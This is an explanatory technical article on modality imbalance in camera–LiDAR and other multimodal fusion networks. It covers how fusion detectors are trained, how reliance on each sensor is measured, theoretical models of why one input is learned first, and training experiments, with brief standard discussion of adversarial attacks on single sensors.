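# Modality imbalance and over-reliance on one sensor in learned fusion networks

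## How fusion networks are trained and what imbalance means

A sensor fusion network is a neural network that combines readings from two or more kinds of sensor to make one prediction. The best-known example is in self-driving cars, where the network that finds nearby cars and pedestrians often uses camera images together with data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. Each kind of input is called a modality. Engineers combine modalities because sensors have different weaknesses, so a second sensor should help when the first one fails. But a network trained on several modalities often learns mainly from one and leaves the others poorly trained or hardly used, a problem known as modality imbalance. Some published work suggests that an attacker might need to interfere only with the sensor on which the network relies, while other work suggests that the attacker might do better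 by targeting whichever sensor is easiest to disturb, even if the network barely uses it.

### Inside a camera–LiDAR detector

Much driving research uses *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars carrying six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR. Each camera takes 12 colour images a second, at 1600 by 900 pixels. These images contain a lot of information about what an object is but very little direct information about how far away it is. The LiDAR sweeps 32 laser beams around the car 20 times a second and returns up to 1.4 million points a second, each with a 3D position accurate to about two centimetres. Its points are sparse and have no colour. According to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), cameras perform badly at night and in glare, while heavy rain or fog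 can hamper LiDAR.

A fusion detector has to convert an image and a point cloud into a common form. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang et al., 2022) describes a detector that is a good example because later researchers have repeatedly attacked and analyzed it. The detector has two branches, one for each modality.

The camera branch first turns the images into a coarser grid of features, which are lists of numbers describing each patch of the image. To locate each patch in space, the branch estimates the probability of each of 118 distances, at half-metre steps between 1 and 60 metres. It puts a copy of the patch's features at each distance along the line of sight, scaled by the probability of that distance. Six cameras yield about two million such points per frame. The branch sorts the points into square cells on a map of the ground and merges those in the same cell. The result is a set of bird's-eye-view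 (BEV) features, which describe the scene as seen from above.

The LiDAR branch has a simpler task because its points already have positions, including the depth that the camera branch must learn to estimate. It groups the points into small boxes, extracts features and flattens these along the vertical axis onto the same kind of map.

The fusion step stacks the camera and LiDAR features for each cell and passes the stack through a few convolutional layers. These layers combine information from neighbouring cells, so they can compensate when a wrong depth estimate has slightly misplaced camera features. A detection head reads the fused map, predicts a heatmap of likely centres for each class of object, and estimates each object's size, heading and velocity. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, describe the same general layout in other leading detectors, though some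 combine features through attention (learned matching between two sets of features) instead of a shared map.

Several earlier designs kept the camera network fixed while the rest of the detector learned. Liu and colleagues trained everything together, from raw input to final boxes. In each training step, the network predicts boxes for a batch of scenes, and a loss function measures how far they are from human-drawn boxes as a single number. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change with each weight, and the optimiser shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

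The loss comes from the fused output alone, so neither branch gets a mark of its own. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *BalanceBenchmark*, write the simplest version, a classifier that stacks the features of its branches, as a sum. For a camera C and a LiDAR L it is

f(x) = W_C Φ_C(x_C) + W_L Φ_L(x_L) + b

where Φ stands for the features from a branch, W for the weights that the last layer gives them and b for a constant. Training makes the sum right. It doesn't require each term to be right, and if the LiDAR term already gets most examples correct, little error remains from which the camera branch could learn.

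Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. In the version that Caesar and colleagues defined, a predicted object counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. For each class and limit, they plot precision (the share of predictions that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) and take the normalised area under the curve, excluding the parts where either is below 10%. mAP is the average of these areas over ten classes and the four limits. A detection that is three metres off counts as correct only under the 4-metre limit, so detectors that locate objects precisely score higher. Because position is what LiDAR measures best, a network that scores well should be expected to rely on LiDAR to some extent.

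### Where the fusion happens

Wei and colleagues describe the main fusion designs as different orderings of three operations: encoding data into features, merging, and decoding features into a prediction. Early fusion merges the raw data, then encodes and decodes the result. Feature-level fusion encodes each sensor's data separately, merges the features and decodes once, as BEVFusion does. Decision-level fusion encodes and decodes each sensor's data separately, then merges the predictions. Feature-level fusion is currently the most common in driving.

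"Late fusion" has two meanings. Autonomous-driving engineers mostly use it for merging finished predictions, while theorists often use it for any network that combines modalities only after each branch has extracted its own features, such as BEVFusion. Here, "late fusion" has the theorists' meaning, and "decision-level fusion" means merging finished predictions.

The choice of fusion level affects what happens when a sensor goes wrong. A decision-level system keeps a complete set of detections from each sensor, and *DecoratingFusion* (2025) credits such systems with high reliability because they still work with one sensor missing. However, they are less accurate. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, points out that they can't exploit links between the sensors' features and depend heavily on the quality of each single-sensor detector.

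### Informativeness, reliance and branch quality

When someone writes that LiDAR "dominates" a network, it's often unclear what they measured. For example, *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) discusses both the heavy weight of one modality in the decision and the poor learning of the other as modality preference. The two often occur together, but they don't have to.

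A modality's informativeness is how well a network trained on that modality alone can do the task. It depends on the sensor, the task and, to some extent, the network's design, but not on any fused network.

A trained fusion network's reliance on a modality is how much the network's output changes when someone alters or removes that modality. The dominant modality is the one the network relies on most. Xu and colleagues measure something close to this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With two sensors, LiDAR's share is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds when the network already has the camera. Their index of imbalance is the gap between the two sensors' shares.

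Branch quality is how well the task can be done from the features of one branch of the fused network. In *UBD-Bench*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measure it with a probe: they freeze the branch, train a new output head on it and record the score. They then repeat this with a branch from a single-sensor network, using a head with the same design, starting weights, data and training budget. The jointly trained branch's score minus the single-sensor branch's score gives the effect of joint training, and a negative difference means that the branch would have been better if trained alone. In the strict sense, modality imbalance means that joint training harms one branch in this way while the network learns another well.

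An invented detector shows how these quantities come apart. Suppose it scores 63 mAP with both sensors working, and its engineers measure the following:

| Measurement, in mAP points | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a network trained on this sensor alone | 40 | 60 |
| Points the fused network loses when this sensor is blank | 2 | 55 |
| Probe score of this branch in the fused network | 38 or 15 | 60 |

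The detector plainly relies on LiDAR. Is that a fault? The first two rows can't settle it. A camera-only network reaches 40, so the images hold plenty of useful information, but most of it may repeat what LiDAR already supplies more precisely. A well-trained network that had correctly weighted the better sensor could produce exactly these numbers. (In real detectors too, LiDAR alone scores well above the camera alone.)

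The probe score distinguishes the two cases. A score of 38 would mean that the camera branch had learned nearly as much as it would have learned by itself, but that the later layers gave it little weight. A score of 15 would mean that joint training had failed to teach the camera branch most of what the images offer. The Shapley index is the same in both cases. LiDAR's share is the average of 61 and 55, or 58 points, and the camera's is the average of 8 and 2, or 5 points, a gap of 53. The repairs would differ, though, because further training of the camera branch makes sense if the probe score is 15 but is close to pointless if it is 38.

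Measured reliance also depends on how engineers alter the sensor's input. A blank image may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the drop in score comes from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. With LiDAR blank, the detector scores only 8, even if a new head could score 38 using the same camera features, because the original head never had to work from those features alone.

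### When one sensor becomes a single point of failure

Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that several kinds of sensor provide "redundancy in the face of sabotage", but the sensors alone don't guarantee it. A sensor is still a single point of failure if disturbing it alone changes the network's output and the clean sensors cannot correct the result. A single-source attack is an adversarial change to one modality while the others stay clean.

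Feature-level fusion makes it easy for a disturbance to spread. Cheng and colleagues show this with a toy network in which each fused feature is a weighted sum of two image features and three LiDAR features. If an attacker shifts the first image feature by Δ, every fused feature shifts by Δ times its weight on that feature, and all the later layers work from these fused features. A single-source attack is therefore possible, but not necessarily effective. Small weights produce only a small shift, and the attack does nothing if the fusion step leaves out the affected feature.

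It is harder to establish whether the clean sensor can correct the result, but comparing an attacked sensor with a missing one helps. The invented detector still scores 61 with its camera blank. If an attack on the images lowers its score to 30, the LiDAR data held enough evidence for 61 and the network failed to use it. A network that could recognise and discount a bad camera would stay near 61 whatever happened to the images. Even that network couldn't correct some failures, such as a misread traffic light, because LiDAR doesn't record colour.

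Decision-level fusion at least keeps each sensor's detections independent of the other's. Cheng and colleagues note that a monitor could raise an alarm when the camera and LiDAR detections disagree, but that it remains uncertain which sensor the car should trust.

### Adversarial attacks and the two expectations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network produce a wrong output. Researchers limit its size by choosing a norm, which is a way of measuring size, and a budget ε, which is the maximum allowed. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, such as one pixel's brightness. The L2 norm measures the overall size of the changes as the square root of the sum of their squares.

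The standard attacks reuse the machinery of training. Backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with each input value as well as with each weight, so an attacker who knows the network can hold the weights fixed and push the input in the direction that raises the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step attack of this sort, which moves every input value by ε up or down according to the sign of its gradient. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a close relative that scales the gradient by its L2 norm. This is the fast gradient method (FGM) in its L2 form:

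x′ = x + ε ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the input back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents it as an attack for any norm in this family, used by someone who knows the model's structure and weights. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD on image classifiers from many random points and kept reaching similar losses. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients won't do much better than PGD.

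Limits on the size of input changes are hard to compare across sensors. For example, there is no common scale for comparing a change of 0.1 in pixel brightness with a shift of 0.1 metres in a LiDAR point. Attacks also differ in how hard they are to carry out in the real world. Cheng and colleagues chose the camera partly because anyone can print a patterned patch, whereas earlier attacks on LiDAR needed laser diodes or industrial 3D printers. A sensor can therefore be fragile because small input changes alter the output a lot, or because those changes are easy to make.

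Researchers disagree about which sensor is the best target for an attacker. Yang and colleagues argue that a network gives its preferred modality more weight in the decision, which amplifies any disturbance in that modality, so the sensor relied on most should be the better target. Cheng and colleagues hold that a fusion model is only as strong as its most vulnerable modality, and they attack through the camera even though they consider it the less important sensor.

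The two are closer than they look, because Yang and colleagues' argument depends on the preferred modality also being fragile. When the same input is both preferred and fragile, an experiment can't show which property made the attack work. A camera–LiDAR detector can separate the two properties if it relies more on LiDAR but its camera is more fragile. In the invented detector, an attacker targeting the sensor it relies on most would choose the LiDAR, because losing it lowers performance by 55 points. An attacker targeting the more fragile sensor would choose the camera, even though losing it lowers performance by only 2 points, betting that false evidence in an image does far more damage than no image at all.

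## Mathematical models of why one input is learned first

Both views about the attacker's best target assume that a fusion network ends up preferring one sensor. Several research groups have tried to explain this preference by studying networks small enough to analyse exactly. They disagree about what determines which sensor is learned first, but their explanations are all consistent with the fact that every branch in late fusion learns from the same error.

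### One error for every branch

The simplest late-fusion classifier, whose output is the sum f = W_C Φ_C + W_L Φ_L + b, gives each class a score (a logit). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and its derivative with respect to the scores is simple:

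∂loss/∂f = p − y

Here y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The chain rule then gives the gradients for the camera's share of the last layer and for the camera features:

∂loss/∂W_C = (p − y) Φ_Cᵀ

∂loss/∂Φ_C = W_Cᵀ (p − y)

The LiDAR gradients are the same with L in place of C. Both branches therefore learn from the same error, p − y, which depends only on the sum of their contributions. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) analyse a network with this structure.

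Suppose there are two classes and the LiDAR branch already scores the correct one 4 points higher than the other. The network gives that class a probability of 0.982, which leaves an error of 0.018. A camera network training by itself on the same example would start from a probability of 0.5 and an error of 0.5, about 28 times as large. So the better the LiDAR branch does on an example, the less the camera branch learns from it.

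The camera branch still learns from examples that LiDAR gets badly wrong, because the error on those examples is close to 1. During joint training, it therefore learns mostly from LiDAR's mistakes. This is a sensible use of a second sensor while both sensors work, but it prepares the network poorly for losing the LiDAR, because the camera branch has learned little from ordinary scenes.

Real detectors have more layers after the fusion step, so their output is not a plain sum. The argument still holds for a detector like BEVFusion, because its first layer after stacking computes a weighted sum of camera and LiDAR features, with weights W_C and W_L. If the gradient at that sum is g, the gradient is W_Cᵀ g for the camera features and W_Lᵀ g for the LiDAR features. When the fused prediction is nearly right, g is small and neither branch learns much.

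The shared error is large for both branches at the start of training, so one branch gets ahead because of the other factor in each gradient. The gradient for W_C contains Φ_C, and the gradient for Φ_C contains W_C. If both start close to zero, they grow slowly at first and then accelerate, so a branch with a modest advantage can fit the data before the other has learned much.

### The phase with only one modality

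Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2023), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how long this lag lasts. A deep linear network has several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them, so it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. The layers multiply each other, which complicates training, but the training is still simple enough to work out on paper.

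Take a network with inputs A and B, two layers of weights for each, a single number as the target and squared error as the loss. Let u be the size of the weights in each layer of a branch, so that the branch as a whole multiplies its input by u². While u is small, it grows according to

τ du/dt = s u

where s is the covariance between the input and the target (a measure of how strongly they vary together) and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The weights grow exponentially from their starting size u₀ and reach full size after a time of about

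t = (τ / s) ln(1/u₀)

If A has the larger covariance, the network learns A first, and the gap is wide because the weights grow exponentially. With u₀ = 0.001 and s_B a quarter of s_A, the weights in branch B have reached only 0.0056 when those in branch A reach 1, so branch B as a whole multiplies its input by about 0.00003.

The network now predicts the target as well as it can from A alone, and progress nearly stops. Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025) show why in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* by writing out the network's gradients. The gradients for A vanish because the remaining error no longer varies with A. The gradients for B would also vanish if the weights in branch B were exactly zero, since each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor. Training gets past this point only because those weights are small but nonzero.

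Branch B keeps growing, but what now drives it is the part of the target that A has left unexplained. Let r_B be the covariance between that part and B. When A and B are single numbers, with covariance c between them, and A has variance v_A,

r_B = s_B − s_A c / v_A

Branch B needs the same total growth as branch A did. It grows at a rate proportional to s_B until time t_A and to r_B afterwards, so

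s_B t_A + r_B (t_B − t_A) = s_A t_A

This rearranges to the ratio that Zhang and colleagues give for the two learning times:

t_B / t_A = 1 + (s_A − s_B) / r_B

As an example, let the target be x₁ + x₂, where x₁ (input A) has variance 4, x₂ (input B) has variance 1 and the correlation between them is ρ. Then s_A = 4 + 2ρ, s_B = 1 + 2ρ and r_B = 1 − ρ². The table gives the learning times in units of τ ln(1/u₀), and the time a network with only input B would need.

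| Correlation ρ | Time to learn A | Time to learn B | Ratio B/A | Time to learn B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 1.67 | 9.3 | 0.38 |

The ratio rises with the correlation, but it is a slightly misleading measure of delay. Between correlations of 0 and 0.5 it rises from 4 to 5 only because the network learns A sooner; the time to learn B doesn't change. The last column measures delay better. With uncorrelated inputs, joint training doesn't delay learning B. At a correlation of 0.5 it doubles the time needed to learn B, and at 0.8 it more than quadruples it. Redundancy between the sensors causes the delay, because the network has already used A to fit the part of the target that it could have learned most easily from B. This is a problem for engineers who add a second sensor precisely because it repeats some of what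 the first one measures.

This problem is easy to miss when watching the loss. At a correlation of 0.8, input A alone explains about 96% of the variance in the target, so the loss drops by about 96% by time 0.18 and then hardly moves until time 1.67. Anyone who stopped training on that plateau would have a network that ignored one of its inputs despite its low loss.

A network on the plateau would also be too sensitive to x₁, because it multiplies x₁ by 1.4 instead of 1 to make up for the x₂ it isn't using. An attacker who shifts x₁ by one unit moves the output by 1.4, while the same shift in x₂ does almost nothing. Once the network has learned both inputs, a one-unit shift in either moves the output by 1. This supports the view that the best sensor to attack is the one the network relies on most, and the robustness bound of Yang and colleagues draws on a similar link between weight and fragility.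 But this result is inevitable in a linear network, because a single weight determines both how much the network uses an input and how strongly it reacts to a small change in it. A nonlinear network can rely heavily on an input without reacting strongly to small changes in it, or the reverse.

### Learned first is not the same as most useful

The order of learning depends on covariance with the target, and an input can have a high covariance simply because its values are large. Let the target be x₁ + 4x₂, with uncorrelated inputs of variance 9 and 1. The covariances are 9 and 4, so the network learns x₁ first. Yet x₁ explains only 9 of the target's 25 units of variance, and x₂ explains the other 16. Fernando and colleagues show the same effect in a toy network, where learning the first modality reduces the loss less than learning the second. They call this "superficial modality preference",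 a term they take from Zhang and colleagues.

Changing an input's units can change which input is learned first. Recording x₂ in decimetres instead of metres would make its values ten times as large and raise its covariance to 40, although it would carry the same information. Real networks usually rescale their inputs and features, so the effect should be weaker in practice. The example is still a good reason not to infer that LiDAR is the more informative sensor just because a network learned to use it first.

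### Fusion depth and permanent bias

Zhang and colleagues also varied the layer at which the inputs are fused, and found that later fusion lengthens the phase in which the network has learned only one modality. Both inputs share the layers after the fusion point, so learning A also trains layers that B needs. Only the weights in B's own layers still have to grow from close to zero. The network therefore learns B almost as soon as A when fusion happens in the first layer, but has to train B's whole branch separately when it happens in the last.

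BEVFusion lies between these cases because its camera and LiDAR branches are deep, but several shared layers follow the fusion step. By this analysis, it should be less prone to a long delay than a network that only adds two finished sets of scores, and more prone than one that merges raw data.

In the examples so far, the network eventually learns B. The bias becomes permanent if r_B is zero, because the remaining error then drives no learning in branch B. This happens when B merely repeats A, which doesn't reduce accuracy while both sensors work. It can also happen when B contains additional useful information, if the network is over-parametrised, meaning that it has more parameters than the training data can determine. If A has at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, a linear network can generally fit every label from A alone, including the random errors in the labels.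 The training error then reaches zero without the network learning B, however much B would have improved its predictions on new data.

Whether a detector reaches that state depends on how completely one branch can fit the training labels. The linear condition does not apply literally to a real detector, because deep nonlinear branches can memorise data in ways that a count of input dimensions doesn't capture.

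The paper also includes experiments with ReLU units, which are nonlinear and set negative values to zero, and with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It reports that the results carry over to nonlinear networks in certain settings.

### Modality competition

In the linear analysis, the data determine which modality the network learns first. Chance plays a larger part in the analysis by Huang and colleagues. They study classification with K classes, where each class has its own pattern in each of two modalities. An example contains the pattern of its true class, a few patterns from other classes and some noise. The true pattern is strong in most examples. With a small probability μ, which can differ between the modalities, the true pattern in a given modality is weaker than the patterns from other classes, and that modality alone isn't enough to identify the class. For LiDAR, such a case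 would be a pedestrian so far away that only a few laser points hit them.

Each branch is a single layer with a group of neurons for every class, and the network adds up their outputs. Near zero, a neuron's output grows as the third or a higher power of its input, so it responds very weakly to small inputs. For larger inputs, the output grows linearly. All the weights start at small random values.

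By chance, some neurons start out slightly aligned with the pattern they will need to detect. Let Γ be the best such alignment for one class in one modality. Early in training it grows roughly as

Γ_new = Γ + η A Γ^(q−1)

where η is the learning rate, A depends on the data and q is the power in the neuron's response, so at least 3. This is faster than exponential growth, and small leads become very large ones. Take q = 3, equal values of A, and starting alignments of 0.011 for LiDAR and 0.010 for the camera. By the time the LiDAR alignment has reached 1, the camera's is only about 0.1. The network then fits that class using LiDAR, the shared error for the class shrinks, and the camera's alignment stays low until training is nearly over.

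The authors prove three things about this setting, all for large K and with high probability:

- A network trained on one modality fits all its training data and has a test error of about μ, so it fails only where the modality itself is inadequate.
- A jointly trained network also fits all its training data, but at least one of its branches is likely to have a test error of 1/K or more when used alone.
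- The test error of the fused network is about p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each modality wins the competition for a class.

Since p₁ and p₂ add up to almost 1, the fused error is a weighted average of the two single-modality errors, so it can't be lower than the smaller of them. If LiDAR were inadequate in 2% of examples and the camera in 10%, and LiDAR won 70% of the classes, the fused network would have an error of 4.4%, compared with 2% for LiDAR alone.

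The result about single branches is weaker than the paper suggests. Huang and colleagues describe an error of 1/K as almost random guessing, but guessing among K equally common classes gives an error of 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes, the proof guarantees an error of only 1%, which a branch would have if it misclassified every example of one class and no others. Huang and colleagues do show that the branch is worse than if it had been trained alone, on their assumption that μ is much smaller than 1/K.

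Modalities compete separately for each class, so a network could learn cars from LiDAR and traffic cones from the camera. A stronger signal improves a modality's chances, but even a much weaker modality has some chance of winning. If the starting weights can decide the winner, training the same network again from a different random start should change the winner for some classes, which would distinguish this theory from the linear one. The paper's experiment, on classifying shop items from images and text, doesn't test that prediction. It does support the idea of separate competitions, because the image branch of the joint network dropped to zero accuracy on particular classes, such as "fabric" and "business", that an image-only network could partly recognise.

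### Modality laziness

Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, offer an explanation in which neither modality dominates. In their model, joint training can leave both branches with too few features because the network needs fewer features when it can draw on two modalities.

One model divides the features a network can learn into uni-modal features, which one modality provides by itself, and paired features, which predict the label only in combination. For example, each modality might contain a sign, with the label depending only on whether the two signs agree. Each feature points to the correct label with some probability, points to the wrong one with a smaller probability, and is otherwise absent. The network learns the most predictive features first and stops when its training error reaches zero. It then predicts by majority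 vote among the features it has learned.

Suppose a LiDAR network needs three features to fit ten training scenes. The first fits seven scenes, the second two and the third one. A camera network also needs three features, which fit six, three and one. A joint network learns the best LiDAR feature and then the best camera feature. If the camera feature fits the three scenes that the LiDAR feature does not, the training error is zero and learning stops after two features. The two separate networks would have learned six in total. On a new scene that shows neither of the two features, the joint network has no learned feature to base its prediction on, while the separate networks have four others that may apply.

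Du and colleagues prove a general version of this. The joint network learns no more features in total, including paired ones, than whichever of the two separate networks learns fewer. Each of its branches is therefore worse than the same branch trained alone, which agrees with their measurements of trained encoders. They also show that combining two separately trained networks will probably beat joint training if the paired features are weak compared with the uni-modal features that joint training missed.

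This analysis is weak in that it assumes the order of learning. It cites experiments in which networks preferred easy features but doesn't derive the preference from gradient descent, whereas Zhang and colleagues do so for linear networks. It also assumes that learning stops completely at zero training error. With cross-entropy, some loss always remains even when every prediction is correct, so in practice learning slows down rather than stopping.

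A newer theory, from *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025), places the problem in the layers after fusion. The paper argues that a modality is lost because some fusion neurons respond to several unrelated features at once, which entangles the modalities, and because neural networks tend to settle on solutions with few independent directions. If the theory is right, a network could lose a modality even when that modality's branch has learned good features.

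### Why a second modality can still help in theory

An earlier proof seems to contradict these results. In *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, Yu Huang, Chenzhuang Du and colleagues (2021) argue that networks with several modalities generalise better than networks with one. Huang and Du later led the work on competition and laziness.

The results are compatible because the 2021 proof assumes perfect training, as noted in the 2022 paper on competition, whereas the later work examines which solution gradient descent actually finds. The proof compares what networks could achieve with the available data. More inputs should help in that comparison, because a fusion network can always match a LiDAR network by giving the camera no weight.

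The joint network in the competition theorem makes no errors on its training data, so the problem isn't poor optimisation in the ordinary sense. Many sets of weights achieve zero training error, some using both modalities for every class and others using only one. The difference appears only on new examples where the learned modality is inadequate. So the 2021 result is a reason to collect data from more sensors, but it doesn't guarantee that joint training will use them well.

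### How well the assumptions fit real detectors

These proofs cover only linear and shallow networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) tests how much depth and nonlinearity matter. In a linear network with one layer and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the gradient for each weight doesn't depend on any other input, so removing a sensor has no effect on how the network learns the rest. But when the network had a hidden layer shared by all the inputs, disabling one input in one simulated task stopped the network from learning another during the early part of training, so inputs can evidently help each other as well as compete.

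The deep linear network later recovered and reached the best solution, but nonlinear networks did not. In the nonlinear experiment, an image classifier was split into two pathways that each received one half of the image, and the input to one pathway was blurred during the first part of training. Training then continued for another 180 epochs (passes through the data) with sharp images. If the blurring had lasted long enough, the units in the last layer still responded only to the pathway that had always received sharp images, and the final accuracy was lower. Informativeness can't explain this result, because the two halves were equally informative. An early disadvantage can therefore last in a nonlinear network even where linear theory predicts recovery, though here the disadvantage was imposed deliberately.

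The restriction to classification is less serious. A detector's heatmap of object centres is a form of classification, and its estimates of size, heading and velocity also send one shared gradient back to both branches. With squared error, that gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining error, but with absolute error it stays the same size until the estimate is exactly right, so a good LiDAR estimate would reduce the camera's training signal less than the classification example suggests.

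The assumption of small random starting weights fails most clearly. Many camera–LiDAR detectors begin joint training with branches already trained on other data or on the same task, and a pretrained LiDAR branch is common. The competition theorem then no longer applies, because the pretrained neurons already detect useful patterns and chance alignments hardly matter. The formula for learning times does not apply either, because it describes two branches whose weights start near zero. New fusion weights on top of a pretrained branch can learn quickly, since their gradient contains features that are already large. The laziness argument applies only to features that the branches still have to learn.

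Pretraining leaves the shared error fully in place and can make its effect stronger. If only the LiDAR branch was pretrained to detect objects, the fused error may be small soon after joint training begins, before the camera branch has learned much about the task. If both branches were pretrained on detection, the camera branch still receives little further training, but it also needs less. The detector could then have a good camera branch and still rely almost entirely on LiDAR.

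Kleinman and colleagues warn against pretraining on one modality and adding others later, because they expect the resulting network to miss information that only the combination provides. They base this on experiments with matching halves and views of images, so for detectors it is only a prediction.

A camera branch pretrained to recognise objects in images is an intermediate case. It can already distinguish a car from a pedestrian, but a detector like BEVFusion also needs it to estimate depth, which it must learn from the fused error in competition with LiDAR. If the shared-error argument is right, joint training should teach the camera branch depth estimation least well, even though the branch would need this ability most if the LiDAR failed.

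## Training experiments on audio, video and synthetic data

The mathematical models predict that joint training can leave a branch worse than training it alone would. Researchers have tested this mostly on networks that give one label to a short video or a picture. These networks take little compute to train repeatedly, and it is easy to train a separate network on each input alone for comparison.

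### A second input that lowers accuracy

Kinetics is a collection of about 260,000 videos, each showing one of 400 human actions. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained classifiers on it with three inputs: the ordinary colour frames (RGB), the sound, and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame. Every input had its own 50-layer network. The joint classifiers stacked the features from these networks, passed them through a few more layers and learned everything from a single loss. All four combinations did worse than the best of their inputs alone:

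| Inputs | Joint accuracy (%) | Best single input (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and RGB | 71.4 | 72.6 (RGB) | −1.2 |
| RGB and optical flow | 71.3 | 72.6 (RGB) | −1.3 |
| Sound and optical flow | 58.3 | 62.1 (flow) | −3.8 |
| All three | 70.0 | 72.6 (RGB) | −2.6 |

The joint networks did worse than the single-input networks on new videos because they overfitted, not because they lacked capacity. They almost always fitted the training videos better.

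To compare inputs, Wang and colleagues divide the growth in overfitting between two points in training by the improvement on held-out data over the same period. Suppose the training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.4 while the held-out loss falls from 2.2 to 2.0. The gap between the two losses has grown by 0.4 and the held-out loss has improved by 0.2, so the ratio is 2, and most of what the network learned in that period was useless on new videos. On Kinetics the sound network overfitted most and the RGB network least. A joint network has one learning rate and one stopping time for both, which is a poor compromise if one branch has started to memorise while the other still has a lot to learn. (Their remedy, Gradient Blending, reweights the losses using this ratio.)

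Standard methods for reducing overfitting hardly helped. Dropout, which switches off random features during training, brought the audio-RGB network to 72.9%, barely above RGB alone. Early stopping left the RGB branch undertrained. Changing the optimiser made the results worse. The joint network trailed RGB alone by 3.7 points with AdaGrad and 2.9 points with Adam.

Joint training does not always fail. On a set of 243,000 videos labelled with sound events, sound alone scored 29.1 mAP (averaged over labels, not boxes), RGB alone 22.1 and the joint network 36.5. Joint training can also fail when neither input is much weaker than the other. On Kinetics, optical flow alone reached 62.1% and sound alone only 19.7%, yet adding flow to RGB lowered accuracy just as much as adding sound.

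### The conditional utilization rate

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) devised a measure of which input a network uses, something a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal. The measure is for networks whose branches exchange information at several depths. In their design, each branch has its own output and loss, and the final prediction averages the two outputs. At each exchange, a small module summarises the features of both branches and uses the summaries to strengthen or weaken individual features in each.

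To find out how much branch A depends on input B, they replace B's summary with its average over the training set. Branch A then still receives plausible numbers, but these contain no information about the current example. The conditional utilization rate of B given A is the relative loss of accuracy:

u(B | A) = (accuracy of A's output with B − its accuracy without B) / its accuracy with B

In a hypothetical camera–LiDAR classifier, the camera output is correct for 80% of examples normally and for 32% when LiDAR's summary is replaced by its average, so the rate for LiDAR given the camera is (80 − 32)/80, or 0.6. The LiDAR output is correct for 82% of examples normally and for 81% without the camera, so the rate for the camera given LiDAR is about 0.01. The difference between the two rates, 0.59, measures the imbalance, and even the camera output depends mostly on LiDAR.

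Real networks produced similar rates. NVGesture contains 1,532 clips of 25 hand gestures, recorded in colour (RGB) and depth. In one network trained on it, the rate was 0.63 for depth given RGB and 0.01 for RGB given depth. These rates measure how much the network relied on each modality, so they don't establish how good the RGB features were.

This happened even though each branch had its own loss. The shared-error argument for late fusion doesn't apply directly here, but a similar one does. Training can reduce the RGB branch's error either by improving its features or by letting in more information from the depth branch. If depth is quicker to learn, the information from the depth branch removes most of the error before the RGB features have improved.

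Wu and colleagues repeated the training with many learning rates and random starts, for 60 networks on NVGesture and 27 on ModelNet40, where the two inputs are pictures of an object's front and back. The average gap was about 0.4 for gestures but only 0.1 for the two views, which are almost equally informative (89% and 88% accuracy alone). Many individual networks were still strongly imbalanced on every task. When they fed the same input to both branches as a control, the average gap was about zero, with individual runs falling on both sides. So a real difference between the inputs determines which one training favours on average, but chance can change which one a single run favours, much as the competition theorem predicts.

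Some of these networks were more accurate than the best single-input network despite their imbalance. On ModelNet40, the joint network reached 90.1%, against 89.3% for the best view alone. On gestures, it reached 79.8%, against 77.6% for the best single input. A fusion network can therefore beat every single-sensor baseline without making good use of all its sensors.

The damage was severe on a set of handwritten digits with a misleading colour cue. Each example pairs a grey image with a coloured one, and the colour almost determines the digit in the training data but not in the test data. A network with only the grey images scored 99%, one with only the coloured images 41%, and the joint network 45%. The joint network relied on the coloured images even though the grey ones were enough for nearly perfect accuracy, so an attacker could break it just by recolouring the digits. The coloured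 image is both the input the network relies on most and very easy to change, so this example can't show which of those properties makes an input a good target for attack.

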